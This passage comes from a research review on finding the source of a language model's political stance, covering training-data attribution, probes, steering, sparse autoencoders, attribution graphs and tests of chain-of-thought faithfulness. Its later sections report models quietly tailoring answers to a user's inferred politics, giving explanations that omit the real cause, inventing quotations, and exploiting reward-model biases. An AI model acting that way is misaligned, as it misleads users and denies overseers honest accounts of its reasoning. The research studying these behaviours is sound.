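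Toxicity is another diffuse trait. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Coalson and colleagues to remove it from a small model. Deleting the 10 per cent of documents with the highest influence reduced toxic output by at most 10 per cent. Deleting half of the corpus reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Whole documents were the wrong unit to score, because their scores mixed real toxicity with common function words and isolated odd tokens. When Coalson and colleagues instead scored short stretches of text and penalised about 2 per cent of the tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

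For a stance, attribution to groups of documents may work better than attribution to single documents. When a model defends immigration, most people want to know whether the cause was newspapers, forums or answers written by another company's model, not which of 10,000 similar editorials was responsible. *GUDA* (2026), a study of image generators, distinguishes attribution to single examples from attribution to groups, which concerns how the output would change if the whole group had been absent from training.

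Adding up the scores of individual documents can understate their combined effect. Suppose that a model defends immigration with probability 1 − e^(−n/2,000), where n is the number of training pages that make the case. With 10,000 pages, the probability is 99.3 per cent. Removing one page lowers it by about 0.00034 percentage points, and adding up that effect over all the pages gives a fall of 3.4 points. But removing all the pages lowers the probability to zero, a fall of 99.3 points. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out more generally that additive scores discard the interactions between training examples.

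Researchers have begun to build methods that estimate interactions between training documents. GUDA instead makes the trained model unlearn a group of documents, rather than retraining the model without them. Matlin and colleagues warn that unlearned behaviour can come back, and they would use unlearning only to choose which groups to test by retraining. Leaving out each of 20 groups in turn, with three runs per group and three with the full data, takes 63 training runs. A well-funded laboratory could do this for fine-tuning data.

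### How the choice of method can choose the culprit

Attribution methods often disagree. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned base models and five datasets. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. Methods from different families ranked the training documents in largely unrelated ways. Schoenegger and Roth also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and across families the predictions were right more than 65 per cent of the time only between the shared-word and text-embedding methods.

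More than one family of methods may be right despite the disagreement, because they measure different things. A keyword method finds documents that resemble the answer, while a gradient method estimates which documents pushed the parameters towards it. But the disagreement lets an investigator choose which documents to blame. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

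Suppose a campaign group wants to blame one newspaper for a chatbot's defence of immigration. The newspaper supplied 5 per cent of the training documents, and every attribution method ranks documents at random. The chance that at least one of the newspaper's articles appears in a method's top ten is 40 per cent. If the group tries four unrelated methods, the chance that at least one top ten includes the newspaper is 87 per cent. The group can then publish that list and not mention the other three.

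Changing the settings of a single method can also change which documents appear most influential. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length so that a few large ones would not dominate, and found that this favoured very short texts. In the Wikipedia model, 22 per cent of the top results for facts were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." With that setting, a site that publishes headlines might look more influential than one that publishes long reports. The results also depend on how the query is worded and how documents are grouped. A newspaper may rank low when documents are grouped by publisher, even though its articles fill a group labelled "pro-immigration opinion".

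Honest investigators can make the same mistake by trying methods until a list looks right. To prevent this, they can choose the method, queries and groups before looking at any results, and publish the rankings from every method they ran. Matlin and colleagues add that different claims need different evidence. An attribution score can support a claim that some documents contributed, but it doesn't show why they did, because the topic, the source and the vocabulary can all produce the same score.

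Accusing a named publisher also requires a removal experiment. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the training data. The investigator could fine-tune one set of models without the newspaper's articles and another without the same number of random articles on the same topics. If both sets defend immigration equally often, the accusation fails, regardless of how the newspaper's articles ranked.

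## Looking inside the network for political stance

Attribution methods search for the training text behind a stance, while interpretability tools examine the trained network. These tools support claims of different strengths. A probe can show that activations contain political information, while steering and ablation can show that changing the activations changes the answer. An attribution graph is a hypothesis about how the network gets from one prompt to one word of the reply. Outsiders can use these tools only on open-weight models.

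### What a probe can show

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. For a property with two values, such as Republican or Democratic, it usually has the form

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, w is a list of weights, one per activation, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the result into a probability. Training adjusts w and b but not the network. The weights define a direction among the activations, and w · h measures how far a text lies along it.

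In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for such directions in three models with 7 billion parameters each. They had each model write the beginning of a statement by each of 552 American politicians (the president and the members of one Congress). They recorded the activations of every attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens. For each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2, they trained a probe to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a measure from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) that political scientists calculate from roll-call votes.

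For politicians not used in training, the rankings from probes on the best heads had a correlation of about 0.85 with the actual scores. With randomly shuffled scores the correlation was about 0.15, so the probes had picked up a real relationship between the heads' activity and the scores. Probes that could learn curved patterns did no better overall, which suggests that a linear probe is enough.

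The probe may have detected little more than party membership, though. If the two parties were equal in size and did not overlap on the scale, a probe that gave every Republican one score and every Democrat another would reach a correlation of 0.87. The correlation therefore can't show whether the heads represent degrees of ideology.

The prompts also contained little besides the politician's name, so the probes might have detected scores the model had memorized. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes to 400 news outlets without retraining them. The probes' outputs correlated with analysts' ratings of the outlets' slant, with coefficients between 0.72 and 0.80. This is better evidence of a general left–right direction, because news outlets have no voting record.

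Even a good probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds when it answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether models could tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones. Probes separated the two well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the human texts as more likely to be AI-written. A model could likewise represent the politics of a text without this affecting what it writes about immigration.

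### A partisan direction from 190,491 tweets

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) probed a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Tam trained a probe for each of the 32 layers to separate Republican from Democratic tweets, and measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14, and rose only slightly afterwards. At layer 18 it was 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets held out of the probe's training.

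When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, it answered correctly for 64.4 per cent of the tweets. Tam concludes that the model encodes far more partisan information than its answers show. The gap is real but smaller than it looks, because accuracy and AUC are different measures. The average readings for the two parties were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If both sets of readings followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify about 83 per cent of tweets correctly.

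Tam also tried a simpler direction, the difference between the average Republican and the average Democratic activations. Its AUC was only 0.715, which Tam takes as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. That doesn't follow, because the probe that reached 0.945 also uses a single direction. The difference between averages may do badly because it ignores how tweets vary in other ways.

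Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is party (+1 for Republican, −1 for Democratic) plus a number for the topic, and the second is just the topic number. The parties' averages differ only in the first activation. A Republican tweet on a topic numbered −2 gives (−1, −2), and a Democratic tweet on a topic numbered +2 gives (1, 2), so the first activation makes the Democratic tweet look more Republican. A probe can learn the weights (1, −1), which subtract the topic number and recover the party exactly.

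### Steering and ablation

To find out whether a direction affects the answer, researchers change the activations while the model writes. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and ‖h‖ is the length of the activation list, the two basic interventions are

Steering: h′ = h + α‖h‖v

Ablation: h′ = h − (h · v)v

Steering moves the activations along the direction by a chosen fraction α of their length. Ablation removes their component along the direction. With activations h = (3, 4), direction v = (0, 1) and α = 0.2, steering gives (3, 5) and ablation gives (3, 0).

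Ablation does not necessarily make a model neutral. Suppose Democratic texts average 1 along the direction and Republican texts average 3. Setting the value to 0 would then put every text further to the Democratic side than the average Democratic text. To aim for the middle, the investigator would have to set it to 2.

Kim and colleagues applied a version of steering to the most predictive heads and collected 1,134 short essays on nine issues. GPT-4o rated the essays' slant after its ratings of a sample closely matched those of ten people from across the political spectrum. The correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for the other two models. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion. The text became incoherent at strengths beyond those in the study. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues,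 2025) reports that a similar intervention shifted models' political answers in several languages.

Tam steered Llama on 150 prompts by shifting its layer 18 activations towards the political left or right by 15 to 30 per cent of their length. Llama completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for covering every American when steered left and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. On a $15 minimum wage, the left-steered text cited an Economic Policy Institute study that found gains for workers, and the right-steered text cited a Cato Institute study that found costs for families.

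Steering also changed the model's answers to some prompts without explicit political content. Asked for the best places to move to, the model recommended Austin and Portland when steered left and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy didn't noticeably change.

The steered model also invented quotations from real people. For example, Tam could not trace a warning about a tax increase of 20 to 30 per cent to the Republican congressman named as its source. Tam thinks this is more serious than a change of stance, because readers tend to believe claims with a named source. But the partisan direction may not cause these inventions. With that direction removed, the model still invented a newspaper byline in response to the prompt about adding justices to the Supreme Court. Several completions read like pages copied from the web, so they may not resemble what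 the model writes in an ordinary chat.

The printed examples are less predictable than Tam's summary suggests. Steering right on "Repealing Obamacare would" produced arguments against repeal. On the Supreme Court prompt, steering left produced a warning, attributed to Barack Obama, against adding justices, while steering right produced a defence of adding them as constitutional. Tam describes three recurring patterns but does not count how many of the 150 prompts moved in the intended direction.

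Ablation also had uneven results. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain description of his office and gave a balanced answer on the minimum wage, but it called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that the lean may be spread over the model's parameters, that partisanship may involve more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what the ablation removed. The position of zero along the direction may also explain the results.

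Several comparisons are missing from the study, and most would take little extra computation.

| Missing comparison | Explanation it could rule out |
|---|---|
| Completions with no intervention | The model would have written much the same text anyway |
| Steering along random directions by the same amount | Any disturbance of that size changes stances or produces invented quotations |
| A classifier that counts words in the tweets | Party names and slogans are enough to identify the author |
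| Tests on members absent from the probe's training | The probe recognises individual members' habits |
| Separate tests for the Trump and Biden years | The probe detects opposition to the current president |

Shuffling the party labels, as Kim and colleagues did with their scores, would be a further check, but it matters less here because the tweets far outnumber the probe's 4,096 weights. The comparison with random directions matters most, because without it nobody can tell how much of the change in the text is specific to partisanship.

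### An author's party and a model's lean

Tam's probe predicts who wrote a tweet, but a model can recognise a Republican tweet without favouring Republicans. Tam then extends the argument from authors to chatbot users, writing that the model adapts its answers to the user's inferred politics. The experiments did not test this, because the steering changed the activations directly and no prompt came from a user whose politics the model might have inferred.

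Kim and colleagues took readings from a probe at each token while Mistral wrote an essay presenting both sides of the immigration debate. The readings were liberal where the essay described the arguments of immigration's supporters and conservative where it described those of its opponents. The readings therefore followed the view under discussion, whether or not the essay endorsed it. The probe also suggested a possible conservative skew in Mistral's writing across many issues, although raters placed the model's unsteered essays on the liberal side, so a reading of zero does not reliably indicate neutrality.

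In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) studied the model that Tam had used. They built a liberal–conservative direction and a good–bad direction from pairs of opposite words, then measured where 9,493 common words fell on each. Without a system prompt, the words' positions on the two directions were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02. When the system prompt told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat, words on the liberal side also tended to be on the good side, with a correlation of 0.75. Under a conservative Republican prompt, the relation was about as strong but reversed.

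By default, then, this model does not seem to represent "liberal" as "good". But most common words have nothing to do with politics, so the result cannot rule out a lean on particular issues. The team found signs of such a lean when they applied probes to contested statements. They had trained the probes to separate true statements from false ones, and acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, using only uncontroversial examples. With no system prompt, the main truth probe gave claims that liberals tend to endorse a median 86 per cent probability of being true, and the morality probes classified nearly all of the liberal positions as acceptable.

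The truth result is hard to interpret because the contested set included climate change and fraud in the 2020 election, where the evidence favors one side. The moral result is closer to a political lean. Both suggest that ablating a party direction completely could leave the model's own preferences in place, because the network may represent them as judgements about what is true or acceptable.

The probes' readings also depended on the system prompt. Under the conservative prompt, the same truth probes put most of the liberal claims below 50 per cent. An investigator should therefore train and test a probe under the instructions that the chatbot uses.

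Labeling activations by what the model goes on to write would make more sense for studying its own stance on immigration. The investigator could record the activations at the end of each question, before the reply, and note whether the reply defends immigration. A probe trained on this data should then predict the stance on questions with different wording, and steering along the probe's direction should change how often the model's replies defend immigration, not just how often they mention it.

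### Political neurons and separate axes

A direction is usually spread over thousands of activations. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked instead for individual neurons, single units in the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. They fine-tuned one copy of a model to lean left and another to lean right on a topic such as immigration, ran the same text through both, and scored each neuron by how much its activation differed. They repeated this for six topics and four models.

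About 4.35 per cent of neurons exceeded the threshold on all six topics, and the team called these general political neurons. It called another 0.65 per cent "topic-specific", but the name is too narrow because the team's formula includes any neuron that passes on some but not all topics. When the researchers copied the general neurons' activations from a right-leaning model into the original, its answers moved right on every topic. Copying the topic-specific neurons' activations mainly affected the topic in question. Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced the unintended spread from one topic to others by 20 per cent on average.

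This adds a possible explanation for why training on one issue can change answers on another. It explains less about the original model's lean, because the method selects the neurons that fine-tuning changed most. Copying their activations back shows where the new stance is, but the old stance may depend on other parts of the network.

The results also seem to conflict over where political stance is located in the network. Zhang and colleagues found most political neurons in the top layers, while Kim and colleagues found the most predictive attention heads in the middle layers and reported that steering from the middle layers onwards had almost no effect. Both may be right, since the studies looked at different components and one of them measured changes due to fine-tuning. The middle layers might represent a political perspective and the top layers turn it into words, but neither study tested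 this.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, object to the single left–right axis. People usually place France's National Front on the far right, for example, but it has supported left-leaning economic policies. The researchers collected about 10,000 statements and learned a separate direction for each of four dimensions: equality or markets, internationalism or nationalism, liberty or authority, and progress or tradition. In Llama 3, activations for pro-market statements, which the scheme counts as right-wing, overlapped with those for pro-liberty statements, which it counts as left-wing.

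Kim and colleagues' single axis may work because votes in Congress fall largely along one line, and the researchers warn that their result may not apply to less polarized countries. Nourji (2026) has since extended the method to the European Parliament. On immigration, a single axis could hide that a model supports open borders on free-market grounds, which combines a right-wing economic argument with a left-wing conclusion.

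### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its labels describe. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels to split activations into features. It works in five steps:

1. Researchers record a layer's activations h for a large number of texts.
2. An encoder turns each list into a much longer one, z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds the original activations as ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.
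4. Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping most of z at zero, either by penalising large values or by keeping only the k largest.
5. People or another language model read the texts that activate each feature most and give the feature a name.

Each feature has its own direction in the decoder, so researchers can steer the model along it as they would along a probe's direction. In May 2024, Anthropic published millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, according to UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024).

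The rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly. In the earlier example of three features sharing two activations, a text that disapproves of wages produces activations of (−1, 0), and two of the features each register at 0.5. Adding their directions at that strength gives only (−0.5, 0), half of the original. The amount missing varies with the layer, the text and the autoencoder, so no single figure covers all models.

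Tam trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on the congressional tweets. In the first version, more than 27,000 features were active on average, too many to interpret, so Tam switched to a version that allowed only 64 to be active at once. At layer 18, a probe on these features had an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for the full activations. Five of the ten most heavily weighted features had a clear political theme. One responded to Democratic tweets about voting rights and democracy, and all 30 of its strongest examples came from Democrats. Another responded to angry language from both parties, so a large weight does not guarantee a partisan meaning.

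Researchers have used features to study value-laden answers in a few other cases. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether turning features up or down could reduce social biases in Claude 3 Sonnet. The study covered 29 features, according to *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, a summary by the education site DAIR.AI. Steering sometimes affected more than its target, but one "neutrality" feature reduced bias on nine social dimensions without making the text worse.

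*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) comes closer to political ideology. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once to find features that only one of them has. The researchers report one feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and another for American exceptionalism. When they strengthened the first on prompts about controversies in other countries, the model began writing about the "Communist Party". They took this to confirm that the feature was specific to the party. But a feature for the party as a topic would pass the same test, so it would help to count how often the steered text defends the party and how often it criticises it.

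Such a feature could help explain the preference for China that Bladon and Bent found in Qwen. If researchers found a similar one in Qwen, they could ablate it and repeat the 31 scenarios. A fall in Qwen's score, with no change on disputes that don't involve China, would be good evidence that the feature produces the preference.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps how features contributed to one output and to each other. Researchers build one in roughly this way:

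1. They choose a prompt and the next word to explain.
2. They replace parts of each layer with sparse features, and hold fixed the model's choice of which earlier tokens to draw on. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) calls the result a local replacement model.
3. They draw a node for each prompt token, active feature and likely next token, and an arrow for each contribution from one node to another.
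4. They remove the weakest nodes and arrows, then group related features under a common name.
5. They change some of the features in the original model to check whether the output responds as the graph predicts.

Suppose that a reply begins with "Immigration" and the next word will be "brings" or "strains". A feature for labour shortages has an activation of 2 and adds 0.6 per unit to the score of "brings" over "strains", so its arrow has a weight of 1.2. The arrow from a feature for housing costs has a weight of −0.5. The part of the activations that the features don't reconstruct adds another 0.3. The total is 1.0, which makes "brings" about 2.7 times as likely as "strains". The named features contribute only 0.7 of that total, which alone would make "brings" about twice as likely.

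*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removed weak nodes and kept those that carried 80 per cent of the estimated influence, so the finished graph omitted up to a fifth of it. The estimate comes from the replacement model, so the omitted share does not measure how much of the original model's behaviour remains unexplained. The graph also does not explain attention, which the method holds fixed. If a user mentions being an immigrant and the reply changes, the graph may show that information from those words reached the answer, but not why the model drew on them.

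No attribution graph of an answer to a contested political question appears to have been published. The closest case may be *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which automated the description of attribution graphs and found groups of features responsible for Llama 3.1 8B giving harmful advice in response to a prompt designed to trick it. According to the paper, all earlier work relied on people's ad hoc interpretations of the features.

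Automation makes larger studies possible. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to group the features. On two-step questions about capitals, it recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. They also annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia completions and used a judge model to select interesting ones for people to review. The intermediate step in the capitals questions is known, but nobody knows in advance what steps should lead to a defence of immigration. A stance also develops over a whole paragraph, so an investigator would need graphs for many words in many replies.

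### Words that a model is ready to use

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. It translates a layer's activations into words that they make the model more likely to write, now or later. The researchers first measure how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ changes those at the final layer, for the same token and for later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts:

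J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

They then multiply an activation by J_ℓ and apply the step that normally turns final activations into word probabilities:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The lens uses W_U, which contains the model's weights for each token in its vocabulary, to produce a ranked list of words, some of which may appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. During safety tests of Claude, the list sometimes included "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. In a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the lens produced "reward" and "bias".

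The paper's leading examples do not include a political question. An investigator could apply the lens at the end of "Should we stop immigration?", before the reply starts, and see whether words such as "racist", "jobs" or "balanced" rank highly. Removing one of these words and repeating the question would test whether that word affected the stance. Comparing a base model with its assistant might be especially useful, because the researchers found that after post-training, the assistant's reactions appear while the model is still processing the user's message.

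The lens covers only words that form a single token, apart from some extensions, so it can miss phrases such as "undocumented migrant". Its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the part it describes. It might therefore miss a political lean that affects the choice of facts without becoming a nameable concept. People outside Anthropic can try the method on open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a small reproduction.

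### The dispute over how far this can go

Sceptics point out that sparse autoencoders often do no better than simpler tools, and the political studies partly support them. Tam's features predicted party slightly less well than the raw activations did. In the study by Kozlowski and colleagues, the conservative system prompt lowered the accuracy of the truth probe built on autoencoder features from 97 to 88 per cent, even on uncontroversial statements, while the other truth probes remained accurate.

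A method can also succeed because the test is too easy. An earlier study removed gender bias from a classifier by ablating features related to gender. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that ablating features for particular words would have been enough. A similar test on politics might remove a feature for the word "Republican" without changing the stance of the model's output on taxation.

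A feature's name may be wrong. People usually name a feature after the texts that activate it, but *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) distinguishes when a feature is active from what it causes. Strengthening a feature that is active on anti-immigration text might make a model argue against immigration, criticise such arguments or refuse to answer.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders attribute some of the poor results to poor use. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering. A 2025 paper by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, cited in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), argues the same, provided researchers choose the right features. These replies defend sparse autoencoders as a way to change a model's output, a more modest goal than explaining everything the model does.

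Doubts about a complete explanation are better founded. *Steering LLMs?* states that the features are not guaranteed to be exhaustive. *Steering grids* cites a paper whose title states that sparse autoencoders "do not find canonical units of analysis", so there may be no single correct list of features to find. The work also takes a lot of computing. Tam used more than 1,000 GPU hours to develop a study of one distinction in one fairly small model.

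Researchers can trace a stance without fully explaining the network. If ablating one direction stops a model from defending immigration, and ablating random directions doesn't, the finding holds even if nobody understands the rest of the network. An investigator who already knows what to look for should probably start with a probe and a steering test. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when nobody has thought of the right label, as with the Communist Party feature.

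### How a stance is carried and where it came from

None of these tools shows where the model learned the stance. Two models could represent a defence of immigration with the same kind of direction, and steering could work equally well on both, even if one learned it from newspaper editorials and the other from fine-tuning answers.

Comparing checkpoints can help show when a model acquired a political stance, but the result is easy to misinterpret. A probe may find the same direction in the base model and the assistant even if the stance came from fine-tuning. Laubrock added 2,000 labelled judgements to a model's fine-tuning data and found that its answers changed while the probe results on the texts changed little. Fine-tuning had mostly altered how the network used information it already represented. Similarly, a base model may represent both sides of the immigration debate, and fine-tuning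 may determine which side appears in its answers.

Laubrock located changes in models' answers about authorship by combining the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another, and by copying activations between checkpoints. In the two models with a checkpoint for each training stage, the answers changed during supervised fine-tuning. The same procedure could identify the stage at which a political stance began to affect a model's answers. Concept Influence could then link the direction associated with that stance to particular training examples, and researchers could test those links by retraining.

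## Judging the model's own explanations

Few people can examine a network's activations, but anyone can ask a chatbot why it defended immigration. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces these explanations and the chain of thought one token at a time, just as it produces the answer, even though they look like direct accounts of what caused it.

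### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the reader. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Suppose a chatbot explains that it defended immigration because immigrants fill labour shortages. This is plausible, since many economists make the same argument. But if the chatbot would have opposed immigration for a user who called himself a conservative, the explanation omits the fact that its answer depended on how the user described himself.

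*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets several conditions for faithful reasoning. One is causal relevance, which means that changing the stated steps can change the conclusion. Another is completeness, which requires the reasoning to disclose every critical cause, though not every internal computation.

Researchers test causal relevance by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists ways to alter it, such as inserting a mistake or replacing the text with meaningless tokens. If a model still defends immigration after its argument about labour shortages is replaced with dots, the argument probably had little effect on its answer. On moral questions, *MoReBench* (2025) gave models an expert's reasoning for the opposite choice and concluded that the content of the reasoning can materially influence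 the final choice. That finding is evidence of causal relevance but not of completeness, because a chain of thought can affect the answer and still omit what shaped the chain of thought.

### Planting a cue

The standard way to test whether an explanation is complete is to add a cue that changes the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. For a political question, the cue can be the user's party. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) began questions with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Across six models, the share of partisan survey questions on which the answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' fell by 28 to 62 percentage points.

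An investigator could use the same sentence to test explanations:

1. Ask "Should the country admit fewer immigrants?" 100 times without the cue. Suppose the model says yes 20 times.
2. Ask 100 times with the cue. Suppose it now says yes 60 times.
3. Read the chains of thought behind those 60 answers. Suppose 15 give the user's politics as a reason.

The disclosure rate is 15/60, or 25 per cent. But the model would probably have said yes about 20 times without the cue, and in those cases it had no influence to disclose. If the cue caused only the other 40 answers, and all 15 disclosures are among them, the rate is 15/40, or 37.5 per cent.

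The investigator also has to decide what counts as disclosure. A chain of thought may note that the user is a Republican without giving this as a reason for the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, count only reasoning that states an intention to tailor the answer. They also calculate how often answers follow the cue without such a statement:

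unverbalized adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − disclosure rate)

In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so 45 per cent of all answers matched the user's politics without any decision to do so appearing in the reasoning.

Confirming that the model registered the cue helps in judging its explanation. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ends its political conversations by asking the model to place the user on a scale from 0 to 10. If a model places the user accurately but its explanation never mentions the user's politics, a lack of information does not explain the omission.

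### What the tests have found

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that they planted cues, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and the models' answers shifted while their explanations did not mention the cues. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more complete.

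Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 academic multiple-choice questions. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

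The hint closest to political flattery attributed a certain answer to a Stanford professor. The disclosure rate was 97.3 per cent under a classifier that accepted any mention of the professor's opinion, but 53.9 per cent under a stricter judge that counted only reasoning that relied on the hint. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor but often gave other grounds for the answer.

People who read only the final answer see far fewer acknowledgements. A keyword search found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3.1, the figures were 89.6 and 1.3 per cent. Young calls this systematic suppression, which is a strong term given that final answers normally leave out most of the reasoning.

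Gema and colleagues tested whether models disclose tailoring their answers to a user's political or ethical preferences. In one scenario, a user asks for help with a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The user's liberal or conservative preference appears either in the message or in a tool result, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. All 15 models disclosed tailoring less often when the preference came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer it. For the same Olmo model, the disclosure rate was 77 percentage points lower for tool results than for user messages. Chatbots that retrieve stored notes about their users may therefore receive a preference in the form that their reasoning is least likely to disclose.

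Some of these answers may have matched the preference by coincidence. Each scenario appeared with both preferences, so a model that always chose the same side would match the cue half the time, and the models' match rate was between 43 and 58 per cent in every condition. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue. But if models ignored tool results more often than user messages, more of the matches with tool results would be coincidences, with no influence to disclose, which would explain part of the gap.

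Reasoning can also hide flattery behind a one-sided argument. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models on factual questions, moral dilemmas and questions about social attitudes. Writing out the reasoning usually made the models less likely to adopt the user's suggested answer. When they did adopt it on a subjective question, the reasoning tended to ignore the trade-offs. A reader would see a coherent case for the user's side and no sign that the user's opinion had influenced it. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026), by contrast, brief reasoning made nine models give in more often when told that experts or most people agreed, so investigators can't assume that reasoning protects a model from social pressure.

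The importance of all these rates is disputed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider a question and find a good argument, which the model then describes accurately in its chain of thought. This defense is less persuasive when the hint is the user's political party, because to understand why the model opposed immigration, a reader needs to know that it would have defended immigration for someone else.

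Tests with planted cues also can't detect causes that nobody thought to plant. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates part of the search for such causes. Its system proposes factors that might affect a decision, varies them in the input, and reports those that change the outcome but seldom appear in the reasoning. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without any planted cue. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) describes a study by Arcuschin and colleagues in which models wrote contradictory justifications because they were biased towards answering yes or no. An investigator could ask whether the country should admit more immigrants and, separately, whether it should admit fewer. If a model answers yes to both and gives good reasons each time, those reasons can't fully explain its answers.

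### Asking afterwards

Asking a chatbot about an answer it has already given is even less reliable. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a reason into the chains of thought of three open models. When asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, the models normally named Einstein more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers inserted an instruction to leave him out, either because pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name or because he was human and "I hate human". On 50 questions of this kind, the expected name usually disappeared from the answer. The researchers then asked the models why it was missing.

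| Model | Disclosed the mild reason | Disclosed the extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The other answers offered unrelated explanations, such as a wish to include a range of scientific fields. The rates for the mild reason may be too low, because they seem to include every answer with an inserted reason, even those that kept the expected name. DeepSeek-R1 kept the name in 44 per cent of those answers, so it may have disclosed the reason in up to about 63 per cent of the answers that dropped it. This correction hardly affects the results for the extreme reason.

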